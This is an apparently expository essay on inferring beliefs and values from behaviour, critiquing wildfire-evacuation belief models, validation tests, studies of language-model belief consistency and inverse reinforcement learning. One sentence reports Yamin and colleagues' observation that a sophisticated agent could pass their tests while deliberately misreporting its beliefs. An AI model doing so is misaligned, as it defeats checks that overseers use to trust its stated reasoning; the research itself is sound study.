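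A researcher can look at leavers and stayers separately, since everyone in each group has the same action to justify. They can also check how strongly the model's predicted probability of leaving correlates with the survey ratings. If it correlates as strongly as the belief variables do, those variables may be no more than a forecast of the action.

### One questionnaire for everything

Each resident reported the warnings, their reactions and their beliefs on one form, at one sitting. Someone who remembers the fire as terrifying may tick the box for embers, report that she acted at once, and give every belief a 5. The model receives the reported warnings, and the researchers test it against belief ratings from the same form, so some of the agreement could come from how people fill in surveys.

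The remedy is to take the warnings from a source other than the survey. In Sonoma County, officials issued orders by evacuation zone. The Marshall fire has a timeline of notices that begins with an order at 11:47 a.m. A researcher could rebuild the model's inputs from such records and check whether the correlations remain. The records could be matched to residents only roughly, because the researchers know only residents' zip codes. Phone location data could similarly supply the actions.

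Records would also help when the order of events is unclear. In the Kincade survey, people who saw flames or embers were slightly more likely to stay. Forrister and colleagues attribute this mainly to people who had already decided to stay and so were still there to see the fire. The survey asked what people saw before they decided, but someone who never meant to leave may not remember a clear moment of deciding. For that person, the action came before the observation, whereas the model assumes that the observation comes first.

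The survey also asked residents about the time before the fire, such as how likely a wildfire had seemed, and their answers may give the model its starting point. Chen and colleagues' published prompts refer to "your history provided above" and include a slot for the resident's previous belief, but they don't show what the history contains. If it includes the pre-fire answers, the model has some information about how worried each resident tends to be, or at least how high their ratings tend to be.

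The "before" answers were collected after the fire, along with everything else. Using them as model inputs would be reasonable if a county surveyed people before each fire season. The simplest check is to retrain the model without them. Another is to rank residents by the pre-fire answer alone. If that gives a correlation near 0.33 for the home belief, the model has added little to what residents had already reported.

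### When a system learns from the ratings

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) describes FLARE, a system that predicts whether a resident will evacuate. FLARE uses the belief ratings instead of setting them aside. A language model reads the resident's survey answers, writes a short account of how she sees the danger, and scores it from 1 to 5. To keep the scores realistic, FLARE stores accounts from the first 70% of the data alongside those residents' real ratings. For a new resident, it looks up the two most similar accounts and uses their ratings as a guide. It also stores its earlier wrong predictions, with notes on what caused them.

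FLARE also differs from the wildfire model in the information it uses about each person. The answers it can use to estimate a person's fear include how they first reacted to officials or to flames. It therefore infers beliefs partly from that person's own actions, which the wildfire model does not do when it makes predictions.

FLARE doesn't seem to match new ratings better than the wildfire model, even though it has access to real ratings. In the wildfire model's tests, FLARE's correlations with the survey were lower on most beliefs. Its developers found that it tends to give ratings near the middle of the scale. They report that it often gave a 3 to residents whose true risk score was 5 and a 2 to those whose true threat score was 1. They point out that beliefs matter most for the decisions of very frightened and very calm people.

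(The names of these scores are a trap for anyone comparing the studies. In FLARE, "threat" refers to injury and death and "risk" to property. The Kincade and Marshall papers use the words the other way round.)

The comparison favours the wildfire model, but it doesn't show that learning without labels works better in general. FLARE uses the ratings as examples to guide a language model, and its main purpose is to predict evacuation. An ordinary regression trained on some residents' ratings and tested on others' would be a stronger baseline. It would also show how well anyone can predict the ratings from residents' circumstances. The FLARE paper acknowledges that self-reports may have recall bias, which a system trained on them would reproduce.

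### A more convincing comparison

Most of these doubts are testable, and several need only the existing data. A researcher planning a new comparison could proceed as follows.

1. Register the comparison before looking at the ratings. The plan should fix the prompts, the anchor strength, the beliefs and the score, and state what result would count against the model. If several versions are in the running, choose between them using one set of residents and report results for another.
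2. Keep all of a resident's answers on the same side of the split between training and test data, along with those of anyone known to live with her. Sort the warnings by the time they arrived.
3. Compare the model with a cues-only baseline, for instance a ranking fixed in advance that puts flames above an official order and an order above a friend's call. Include the same language model without any training on evacuations. The pre-fire answers and the predicted probability of leaving should each have a turn as well.
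4. Score the model between persons, by comparing residents who got the same warning. Then score it within persons, by checking whether a resident's probability rises from one warning to the next when her rating does. The within-person score removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes real differences in how worried they were, so neither score can replace the other.
5. Measure reliability by asking some residents the same questions again a few weeks later, and report the correlations with and without the correction. The Kincade survey already contains a rough check, because it asked residents a second time about damage to the home and neighbourhood, as they had seen it when they decided what to do. A high reliability would not rule out hindsight, since a person can misremember in the same way twice.

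## Checking inferred beliefs without a survey

A survey taken after a fire measures only what residents remember believing. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by testing the inferred beliefs with new actions, simulated people, experiments or physical signals such as eye movements. These tests vary widely in how much they tell us about real people. The weakest is to check whether the model predicts the actions of people outside its training data.

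### Predicting what new people do

Chen and colleagues compared the wildfire model's predictions with those of several other systems. The table shows the results when all of them used the language model Qwen3-8B. Direct prompting means asking the language model what a resident would do.

| | Intermediate actions: accuracy | Macro-F1 | Final decision: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire model | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.916 | 0.902 |
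| FLARE | 0.679 | 0.410 | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| AutoToM | 0.386 | 0.183 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Direct prompting | 0.280 | 0.163 | 0.689 | 0.408 |

A system can have high accuracy by always predicting the most common action, which is why the table includes macro-F1. The F1 score for an action is high if the system finds most of the people who took that action and rarely predicts it for anyone else. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one.

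Direct prompting seems to have failed in this way on the final decision. If 68.9% of residents made the same choice, presumably to leave, a system that predicted that choice for everyone would have an F1 score of 0.816 for leaving and 0 for staying, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.408. These match the scores in the table for direct prompting, which got the same pair of scores with four other language models.

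The wildfire model clearly does better than that. With six language models, its accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 on intermediate actions and from 0.87 to 0.96 on the final decision. But it learned from the actions of other residents, while direct prompting did not, so its lead may come from the training data rather than from its belief variables. The comparison lacks the baseline we would most like to see, an ordinary classifier trained on the same survey answers.

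Unless the table contains a mistake, the published scores also suggest that the systems were not all tested on the same residents. With Llama-3-8B, AutoToM predicted the final decision with an accuracy of 0.839 and a macro-F1 of 0.456. If 31% of residents had made the less common choice, as the direct prompting scores imply, an accuracy of 0.839 would mean a macro-F1 of at least 0.77. AutoToM's scores fit a group in which about 84% made the same choice and AutoToM predicted that choice for everyone.

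Even winning a fair comparison of predictions would not show that the inferred beliefs are right. Models A and B, which are observationally equivalent, would score the same on any number of new residents. When Chen and colleagues removed the anchor, the inferred beliefs were reversed, yet accuracy on intermediate actions rose slightly. Good predictions show that a model has learned how people tend to respond to news, but bad predictions are more informative, because beliefs that don't help predict actions can hardly explain them.

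### Recovering beliefs from simulated people

A recovery test checks whether the wildfire model can infer the beliefs that a researcher assigned to simulated residents. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend simulating data before analysing real data, partly to find out whether an experiment can reveal the process it is meant to study.

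1. Keep the real residents' backgrounds and warnings, so that the simulated data have the same size and the same gaps as the survey.
2. Choose a belief transition prior and an action model. Use them to draw each resident's beliefs and then her actions, and save both.
3. Train the model on the news and the actions only, from several random starts.
4. Compare the inferred beliefs with the saved ones. Check the correlation, and also check that about 70% of residents to whom the model gives a probability of 0.7 really hold the belief, which the survey ratings could not test.
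5. Repeat the test with simulated people who decide in ways the model does not allow.

The researcher also needs to know the highest correlation between inferred and true beliefs that is possible, because a researcher who expected one near 1 would reject a model that was working perfectly. Suppose half the simulated residents get a phone call, half see embers, and all follow Model A. Even if the model learns every probability exactly, its inferred beliefs will correlate with the true ones at only 0.69, because some frightened people stay and some calm people leave. If it uses only the news, as the wildfire model does when it makes predictions, the highest possible correlation is 0.50.

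Some of the simulated residents should also behave in ways that a language model would not expect. For example, a researcher could simulate a town where phone calls frighten people more than embers do. If the trained model still infers that embers frighten them more, the inferred beliefs come mainly from the language model and not from what people did.

The fifth step is the most important, because real people will not follow the chosen action model exactly. Suppose that 30% of residents believe their home is in danger, and that 80% of believers and 20% of the others leave without an official order. A deputy then orders everyone out. The order changes nobody's beliefs but multiplies each person's odds of leaving by six, which is about as strong as the association in the Kincade survey. Now 96% of believers and 60% of the others leave, which is 70.8% of all residents.

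A model that has correctly learned the figures of 80% and 20%, but allows orders to work only through beliefs, can match the share who leave only by estimating that 85% of these residents believe their home is in danger (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71). Its prediction of how many leave is then exactly right, but its estimate of how many believe their home is in danger is nearly three times too high. We can see the error only because we chose the beliefs ourselves.

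Wilson and Collins also advise researchers to include competing models that could plausibly be right, and to put as much effort into fitting them as into fitting the model they favour. One of their examples is a *choice kernel*, a model in which people tend to repeat their recent actions, whether or not those actions were rewarded. For wildfires, this kind of model would describe residents who keep packing because they have already started. The belief model would be wrong if it were trained on these residents and attributed their continued packing to steady alarm.

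Another check is to simulate new behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with the original data. Wilson and Collins illustrate this with two simulated learners, one that uses the state of the task and a "blind" one that ignores it. They fitted a state-based model to both. Its simulations reproduced the state-based learner's learning curve but not the blind learner's, which showed that the model was wrong for the blind learner. This check would miss the error with the deputy's order, though, because the wrong model reproduces the share of people who leave.

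A successful recovery test shows that the method can work if people resemble the simulated ones. It gives little evidence about real residents, but a model that can't recover beliefs from ideal data is unlikely to recover them from a survey of a few hundred people.

### Stories with known beliefs

Many tests of theory of mind use short stories, because the writer decides what each character knows. For example, a woman hangs her car keys on a hook, and her husband moves them to a drawer while she is in the shower. The test asks where she will look for the keys, and the correct answer is the hook, because she believes they are still there.

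Chen and colleagues tested their method on three collections of stories: SimpleToM, in which each story involves one belief, and BigToM and OpenToM, in which each involves two. They trained it without belief labels and compared it with AutoToM, direct prompting and SimToM, which prompts a language model to take a character's perspective before it answers. They used five language models on each collection, which gave 15 comparisons.

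The method had the highest accuracy on beliefs in eight of the 15 comparisons. It had the highest accuracy on actions in 11 and tied for the highest in one. The results for SimpleToM with Llama-3-70B show how much accuracy on beliefs can differ from accuracy on actions.

| | Accuracy on beliefs | Accuracy on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.857 | 0.933 |
| SimToM | 0.980 | 0.930 |
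| AutoToM | 0.979 | 0.847 |
| Direct prompting | 0.968 | 0.756 |

The method that best predicted the characters' actions was the worst at inferring their beliefs. Because those beliefs were known, this is direct evidence that a method's accuracy on actions is a poor guide to its accuracy on beliefs.

Chen and colleagues point out that these stories have a single step and few beliefs, so there is little to gain from modeling how beliefs change and interact. That is a fair explanation for a modest advantage, but it doesn't explain why the method did worse than simply asking the language model.

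High scores on these tests show that a method can infer what a character ought to believe from what she has seen. But people in a fire also misremember, panic and trust the wrong neighbour, and stories like the one about the keys don't test whether a method can infer the beliefs of someone who draws the wrong conclusion.

### Changing the beliefs inside the model

Another test changes the belief variables themselves. Reversing the beliefs that the wildfire model inferred most confidently changed its predicted intermediate action in 65% of cases. Chen and colleagues also reversed uncertain beliefs, setting probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5 to 1 and those between 0.5 and 0.6 to 0. This changed the predicted action in only 16% of cases. The average change in the action's probability was 0.29 for confident beliefs and 0.055 for uncertain ones.

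They conclude that the beliefs the model is confident about strongly influence its predictions. But reversing a confident belief moves its probability by at least 0.8, while reversing an uncertain one moves it by between 0.5 and 0.6. The number of beliefs changed may also differ. If a resident has five confident beliefs and one uncertain belief, the first test changes five beliefs and the second changes one. For a resident with no uncertain beliefs, the second test changes nothing. A fairer comparison would change one belief at a time, always by the same amount.

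Reversing several beliefs at once can also produce combinations that no resident is likely to hold, such as being sure that the fire will destroy her home but leave the neighbourhood undamaged. The model has had little or no training on such combinations, so its predictions for them may be unreliable.

This test is also easy to pass, because if news affects a model's predictions only through its belief variables, any model that responds to news must also respond to those variables. Passing can't show that residents use their beliefs in the same way.

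### Changing what people are told

A test on people would change their beliefs instead of the model's. Researchers would first put new information into the model and record its prediction. They would then give the same information to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare what the two halves do. Because chance decides who gets the information, a difference between the halves can't be due to one half having been more anxious or better prepared from the start.

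Such an experiment could distinguish between Models A and B. Suppose each household gets a live aerial picture of the fire at the end of its street, which convinces everyone that their home is in danger. Of 50 households, Model A predicts that 40 (80%) will leave and Model B predicts that 49 (98%) will. That difference is too large to attribute to chance.

A less convincing message would not show which model is right. If 74% of people left after getting an ordinary text, Model A would imply that the text had convinced 90% of recipients, and Model B that it had convinced 73%. To choose between the models, the researchers would need to know how many people the text convinced. They could ask a separate random group who got the same text, so that the questions don't influence the people whose actions they are studying.

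The message should change only what people believe about the fire, so it shouldn't also offer horse owners free stalls at the fairground. It also shouldn't come from the sheriff, since people may treat it as an order and leave even if they aren't frightened.

A county could do this safely by adding a map to a random selection of its warnings, as long as every household got at least the usual information. A virtual evacuation would be easier to run, but people may take more risks when their own property isn't in danger.

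If the model correctly predicts the effect of new information, and a separate group confirms that the information changed the relevant belief, we have good evidence that the belief affects behaviour roughly as modelled. The experiment measures differences between groups, so it doesn't reveal what any one resident believed.

### Watching where people look

For some beliefs, a person's physical responses may provide evidence that doesn't depend on her choices or on what she says. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) tested whether eye movements reveal where someone thinks a hidden object is.

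Three monkeys and five people used a joystick to steer across a virtual plain. At the start of each trial, a circular target flashed on the ground and disappeared. The subject had to steer to where it had been and stop. There were no lasting landmarks, so subjects had to use the apparent flow of the ground past them to judge how far they had moved. The median journey took 1.9 seconds for the monkeys and 2.7 seconds for the people.

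The researchers compared where each subject's eyes pointed with where they would have pointed if they had stayed on the invisible target. Their *target-tracking index* is the square root of the share of the variation in actual eye position that the calculated position explains. It is 1 if the subject always looks at the target's location and 0 if the actual and calculated positions are unrelated.

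| | First half-second after the target disappeared | Last half-second of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The index stayed above zero to the end, even though there was nothing at that spot to look at. But squaring the figures shows that the target's location explained only about 3% of the variation in people's eye position by the end, down from about half at first.

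The index may also understate how closely gaze follows belief, because it uses the target's true location. Someone who has lost track of the target will have a low index even if she looks steadily at exactly where she believes it is. Two other results support the link between gaze and belief. Subjects who tracked the target better also stopped closer to it, and people navigated less precisely when the researchers made them keep their eyes still. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest that gaze may reveal beliefs as they change.

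*Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Choi, Alefantis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to changes of mind. Humans and monkeys saw two goals one after the other and sometimes switched from the first to the second. Their eye movements, which followed the invisible target, predicted when they would switch.

But people also look at things for other reasons. According to *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, people in virtual mazes divided their gaze between the reward's location and the parts of the maze that mattered for reaching it, and the division depended on how complex the maze was. A researcher who assumed that they always looked where they believed the reward was would often be wrong.

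In a virtual evacuation, gaze might show where a resident thinks the fire is after smoke has hidden it. The researcher could infer this believed location from the resident's steering alone, then check it against her eye movements. Agreement between the two when she is wrong about the fire's location would be strong evidence for the inferred belief, because the true location can't explain it. This check is harder to apply to a belief like "I might die", which has no obvious corresponding eye movement.

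### Whether actions reveal more than the stated belief

Two recent tests use language models as subjects. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, and it has no memory of its earlier answers unless they supply it. This allows experiments that would be very difficult with people.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities a language model states can account for its decisions. If they can, then its decision should tell us nothing more about the truth once we know the stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If 45% of the patients it diagnosed have the disease and 20% of the others do, then its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. In symbols, the condition is

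$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the information about the patient, $\theta$ is whether the patient has the disease, $P_E$ is the stated probability and $a$ is the decision. The symbol $\perp$ means that $a$ and $\theta$ are independent, here among cases with the same stated probability.

A second condition is that stated beliefs should guide actions. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. The proof doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences.

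The study tested four language models on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each task and five repetitions. Each model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted patients' true conditions from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for each of the other three models. For two of those three, the confidence interval included zero. Nine combinations clearly passed the second condition, six were borderline and one clearly failed.

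An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random satisfies the first condition, so the second is needed. Even passing both would not have proved that an agent reports its beliefs truthfully because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass both while deliberately misreporting them.

A researcher could apply the first condition to residents in a wildfire without a survey by using the model's inferred belief in place of a stated one. Among residents with the same inferred probability that their home was in danger, the researcher would compare how often fire reached the homes of those who left and of those who stayed. If the rate was higher for those who left, the residents may have known something that the inferred belief misses. The damage records would come from the county, so the check would not rely on anyone's memory.

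But two of the test's assumptions are doubtful for people. One is that what an agent wants depends only on the action and the true state. Suppose horse owners are slow to leave and tend to live on hillsides where homes are more likely to burn. Staying would then predict fire damage, even among people with the same beliefs. The researcher could compare horse owners only with one another, and do the same for other circumstances that affect what people want.

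The other assumption is that the action doesn't change the outcome. A diagnosis doesn't give anyone heart disease, but a resident who stays and hoses down her roof may save the house. The researcher could instead measure whether the fire reached the edge of the property, which the resident has less power to change.

Asking people about their beliefs can also change what they do next, according to research cited by Yamin and colleagues. They avoided this by using separate conversations, but a resident who has just estimated her chance of losing her home will still remember doing so when she decides whether to leave.

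### Whether one belief explains many decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a latent belief variable much like those in the wildfire model. They gave nine language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying a hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

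Their model assumes that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision $j$,

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\big(z/(1-z)\big)$. The requirement that $\beta_j$ be positive prevents the belief from coming out reversed. The model also ties the scale of $z$ to the probabilities that the language model states, so both the direction and the scale have anchors.

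Many of the decisions were the same choice described in different ways. For example, in one prompt the rule was to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test. In a third, a bet won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who maximises the expected result should say yes to all three whenever the chance is above one third.

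For new cases, the researchers inferred $z$ from the three probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions remained accurate when the area, or the way of describing the choice, was not in the training data. Adding a second latent number did not noticeably improve them.

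Weaker language models were less consistent, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. They may still have held the same belief in both cases but applied a different threshold for acting on it.

The results also show that beliefs can change with further thought. Smolin and Wilder had two of the language models reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a resident talks to her husband after the warning and before deciding, she may similarly act on a different belief from the one she had when the phone rang.

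Passing this test is better evidence for an inferred belief than predicting one kind of action, because a variable that only encodes one decision would be unlikely to predict many others. A researcher could run a small version of the test on the wildfire model by inferring a resident's beliefs from whether she packed and whom she called, and then predicting whether she would move the horses or hose down the roof.

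The main obstacle is that the wildfire surveys contain hundreds of people who each faced only one fire. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model separately to each language model, using its answers about hundreds of cases. If a language model is cautious in general, the fitted thresholds account for that, and $z$ captures what changes from case to case. If some people in the surveys are cautious by nature, they will pack early, leave early and hose down the roof whatever they believe about the fire. A single latent variable would then predict all these actions well, but it would measure people's caution instead of their beliefs about the fire.

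To separate the two, each person would have to face many fires, which is possible only if the fires are imagined or virtual. A researcher could give each volunteer 30 scenarios with different warnings and ask for several decisions about each. The researcher should ask for each decision about a scenario in a different session, because people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, and that consistency could look like a shared belief. Smolin and Wilder's language models could not match their earlier answers in this way, because they answered each question without memory of the other 15.

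## From inferred beliefs to inferred values

It is hard to know what someone wants without knowing what she believes. Suppose the woman on the hillside stays, although leaving would take only 20 units of money and trouble. If she chooses sensibly, the loss she would suffer if fire reached her home, multiplied by the probability she gives to that happening, must be less than 20. An observer who assumes she knows the true probability, 0.3, will conclude that the loss is under 20 / 0.3, or about 67. But if she believes the probability is only 0.02, the loss could be anything under 20 / 0.02 = 1,000.

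This matters to anyone who tries to help her. Suppose she would really lose 900, mostly because of the horses, and the county could prevent the loss by sending a trailer at a cost of 50. The trailer would save her 0.3 × 900 = 270 on average. But suppose an official mistakes her ignorance of the danger for indifference to her animals and concludes that her loss would be under 67. The official then expects the trailer to save her at most 20 and sends it to someone else.

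*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. The broader term *value learning* means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour and judgements, usually so that it can act on what it infers.

In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, developers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The recommended routes improved by 16% to 24% on the developers' measure of quality. Even at that scale, if a driver takes a hilly back road because she hasn't heard of the new bypass, her choice will look like a preference for hills.

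### The usual method and its assumption

The standard model describes a person who is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and then finds herself in a new state $s'$. Her probability of taking each action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $V(s') = \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$ measures how good the next state $s'$ is. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Actions with a higher $Q$ are more likely, but the person sometimes takes a worse one. An algorithm searches for the reward that makes her recorded actions most probable.

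The *dynamics*, $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state after each action. Since the formula describes how she decides, $T$ should contain the probabilities she believes. Most methods use the true probabilities instead, which again assumes rational expectations.

### What stays open when the beliefs are right

Suppose the observer knows exactly what a resident expects. Each hour she either stays at home or drives to a shelter, where she remains. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 every hour from now on is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives two invented accounts of what she wants.

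| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour at home | −1 | −1 |
| Driving to the shelter | −5 | −14 |
| Each hour in the shelter | 0 | +1 |
| **Total if she stays** | **−10** | **−10** |
| **Total if she leaves, road open** | **−5** | **−5** |
| **Total if she leaves, drivers turned back half the time** | **−9.1** | **−17.3** |

In the second account she hates the drive much more but enjoys the shelter, and the two differences cancel out. While the road is open, both accounts predict the same behaviour, however long the observer watches.

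The two accounts predict different behaviour when a roadblock gives drivers a 50% chance of being sent home on each attempt. In the first account, she still does better by setting off, repeatedly if necessary, than by staying. In the second, she would face the awful drive for only a 50% chance of the pleasant part, so she stays. A reward can therefore fit her past behaviour perfectly and still lead to a wrong prediction of what she does next.

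Computer scientists call this ambiguity *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s')$$

In the example, the shelter has a potential of 10 and home has a potential of 0, so the reward for driving to the shelter falls by 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for each hour there rises by 10 − 9 = 1. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that this change adds $\Phi(s)$ to the $Q$ of every action in a state, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kang also restates earlier results showing that, in this model with given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential in this way.

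*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the same gap starting from the values of states. For any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. In a model with 100 states, the behaviour therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

One reward that always fits is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of how often she takes each action. Rawat and Rust use it to show that a perfect fit means little, since it amounts to the absurd explanation that she wants to do whatever she does. In the formula above, it gives every state a value of zero whatever the dynamics are, so it predicts that she will behave the same way after any change in the world.

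### Fixing the reward

Economists often close the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the data but may make wrong predictions when conditions change.

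Both descriptions are fair. If we set the value of an hour in the shelter to 0, we choose the first description, and her behaviour on the open road will never contradict that choice. But if she enjoys the company in the shelter, we will be wrong about the roadblock.

The other remedy is to watch people in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that if two people share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their behaviour identifies the reward up to an added constant. In this example, we could tell the two accounts apart by watching what happens at the roadblock.

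This works only if the researcher knows what people believe in both environments. Suppose the second account is true, but the resident hasn't heard about the roadblock, so she sets off just as before. A researcher who assumes she knows about it will wrongly conclude that the first account is right, and the extra data will make that conclusion look better supported.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition on the two environments into a matrix calculation that is easy to check. It also proves that no number of people or environments can identify the whole reward if the model includes something that people can't influence and that changes only according to its own past, as wind might. A resident may hate windy days, but her choices don't change the wind, so her dislike lowers the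 value of every option equally and doesn't affect what she does. The paper lists wildfire management among the real problems with variables like this.

That gap is often harmless if the goal is only to predict her choices. It matters more when an AI system is meant to assess how well her life is going, or when it can change something she can't.

### Learning what someone thinks the controls do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring what people want when their beliefs about the dynamics are wrong. They assume that a person who seems to act badly may be acting well given her beliefs. They first infer those beliefs from tasks where the researcher knows what she wants, then use them to infer what she wants in other tasks.

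Ordinary methods for learning dynamics don't help with the first stage because they learn from records of what happened after each action. If someone presses "left" and the cursor moves down, the record shows what the key does but not what the person expected it to do.

For each training task $i$ with a known reward $R_i$, the method instead learns a function $Q_i$, and it learns one set of believed dynamics $T_\phi$ for all the tasks together. It minimises

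$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small when $Q_i$ makes them likely. The second penalises any $Q_i$ that doesn't follow from the known reward and the believed dynamics, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Together they favour beliefs under which a person pursuing the known goal would have acted as she did.

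One training task is not enough to infer a player's beliefs. If she is always trying to reach the same target, every key she presses can be explained by a belief that the key takes her straight there. When the target moves, she presses a different key from the same position, or the same key with a different aim, and one set of beliefs has to explain her actions for both targets. Training on more tasks therefore leaves fewer sets of beliefs that fit what she does.

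Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs directly. In this version, a person may be confused about which action does what, but she must expect each action to do something that one of the available actions really does. For instance, she may press "left" expecting it to do what "down" does, but she can't believe that a key will carry her across the whole screen.

In the second stage, the researcher puts the learned beliefs into a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the true dynamics and infers the reward on a new task. A computer can also use the beliefs to help someone without inferring a reward. It predicts where she thinks her action will take her, then carries out the action most likely to take her there.

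### Simulated players and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first simulated users who mixed up the direction keys while moving around a grid of 49 squares. Any square could be the target, so there were 49 possible tasks, and the method used 1,000 attempts at each training task. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The restriction to possible moves helped when a user had the same confusion everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion depended on the user's position.

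In a second simulation, the user moved a point around a plane with the arrow keys and believed it had no inertia. She thought the keys set the point's speed, when they actually changed its speed, so she kept overshooting. The method correctly inferred both mistakes.

The test of reward learning also used the grid. The algorithm failed to learn what the user wanted when it assumed she knew what the keys did, but it recovered accurate rewards when given the learned beliefs. This is good evidence that the two stages work together, although the simulated users planned exactly as the method assumes, and real people may not.

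Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

The researchers represented a player's beliefs as a mixture of 100 randomly chosen versions of the game's physics. The game's speed mattered most. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which also made the forces on the lander seem weaker, and they often crashed.

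With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute, up from 18.

The result is convincing evidence that the assistance helps, but weaker evidence about what players believed. Nobody knows what they thought about the physics. A player who knew the right speed but couldn't react in time might have looked like someone who thought the game was slow. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people who understand the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because planning is hard. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, whatever they believed. A third condition that only slowed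 the lander would have shown how much of the benefit came from modelling beliefs.

The human study didn't test whether the method can infer what people want, since the researchers knew that everyone wanted to land between the flags. It also found much the same beliefs in everyone. The model that assisted each player was fitted to earlier players' rounds, and it matched the one the researchers later fitted to that player's own rounds. But on the hillside, we want to know how neighbours differ.

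The method assumes that beliefs about the dynamics stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone practiced at the controls but less so for someone who hears new reports every hour. In their tests with continuous movement, the researchers described beliefs with at most seven numbers, and they say larger models would need better ways to rule out false solutions.

Still, the approach could be adapted to evacuation. Volunteers could play a game about escaping a fire in which the only aim is to reach the shelter quickly, and their routes would show which roads they expect to be open. Researchers could then add horses to the game and infer how much each volunteer would risk for them.

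### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

When no task has a known reward, a researcher has to infer both rewards and beliefs from the same actions. Reddy and colleagues say that their method can do this in principle, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to learn. On the grid, they compared their two-stage method, which learns the beliefs first, with a variant of an earlier algorithm that learns rewards and dynamics at once. The variant did better than choosing at random but much worse than the two-stage method.

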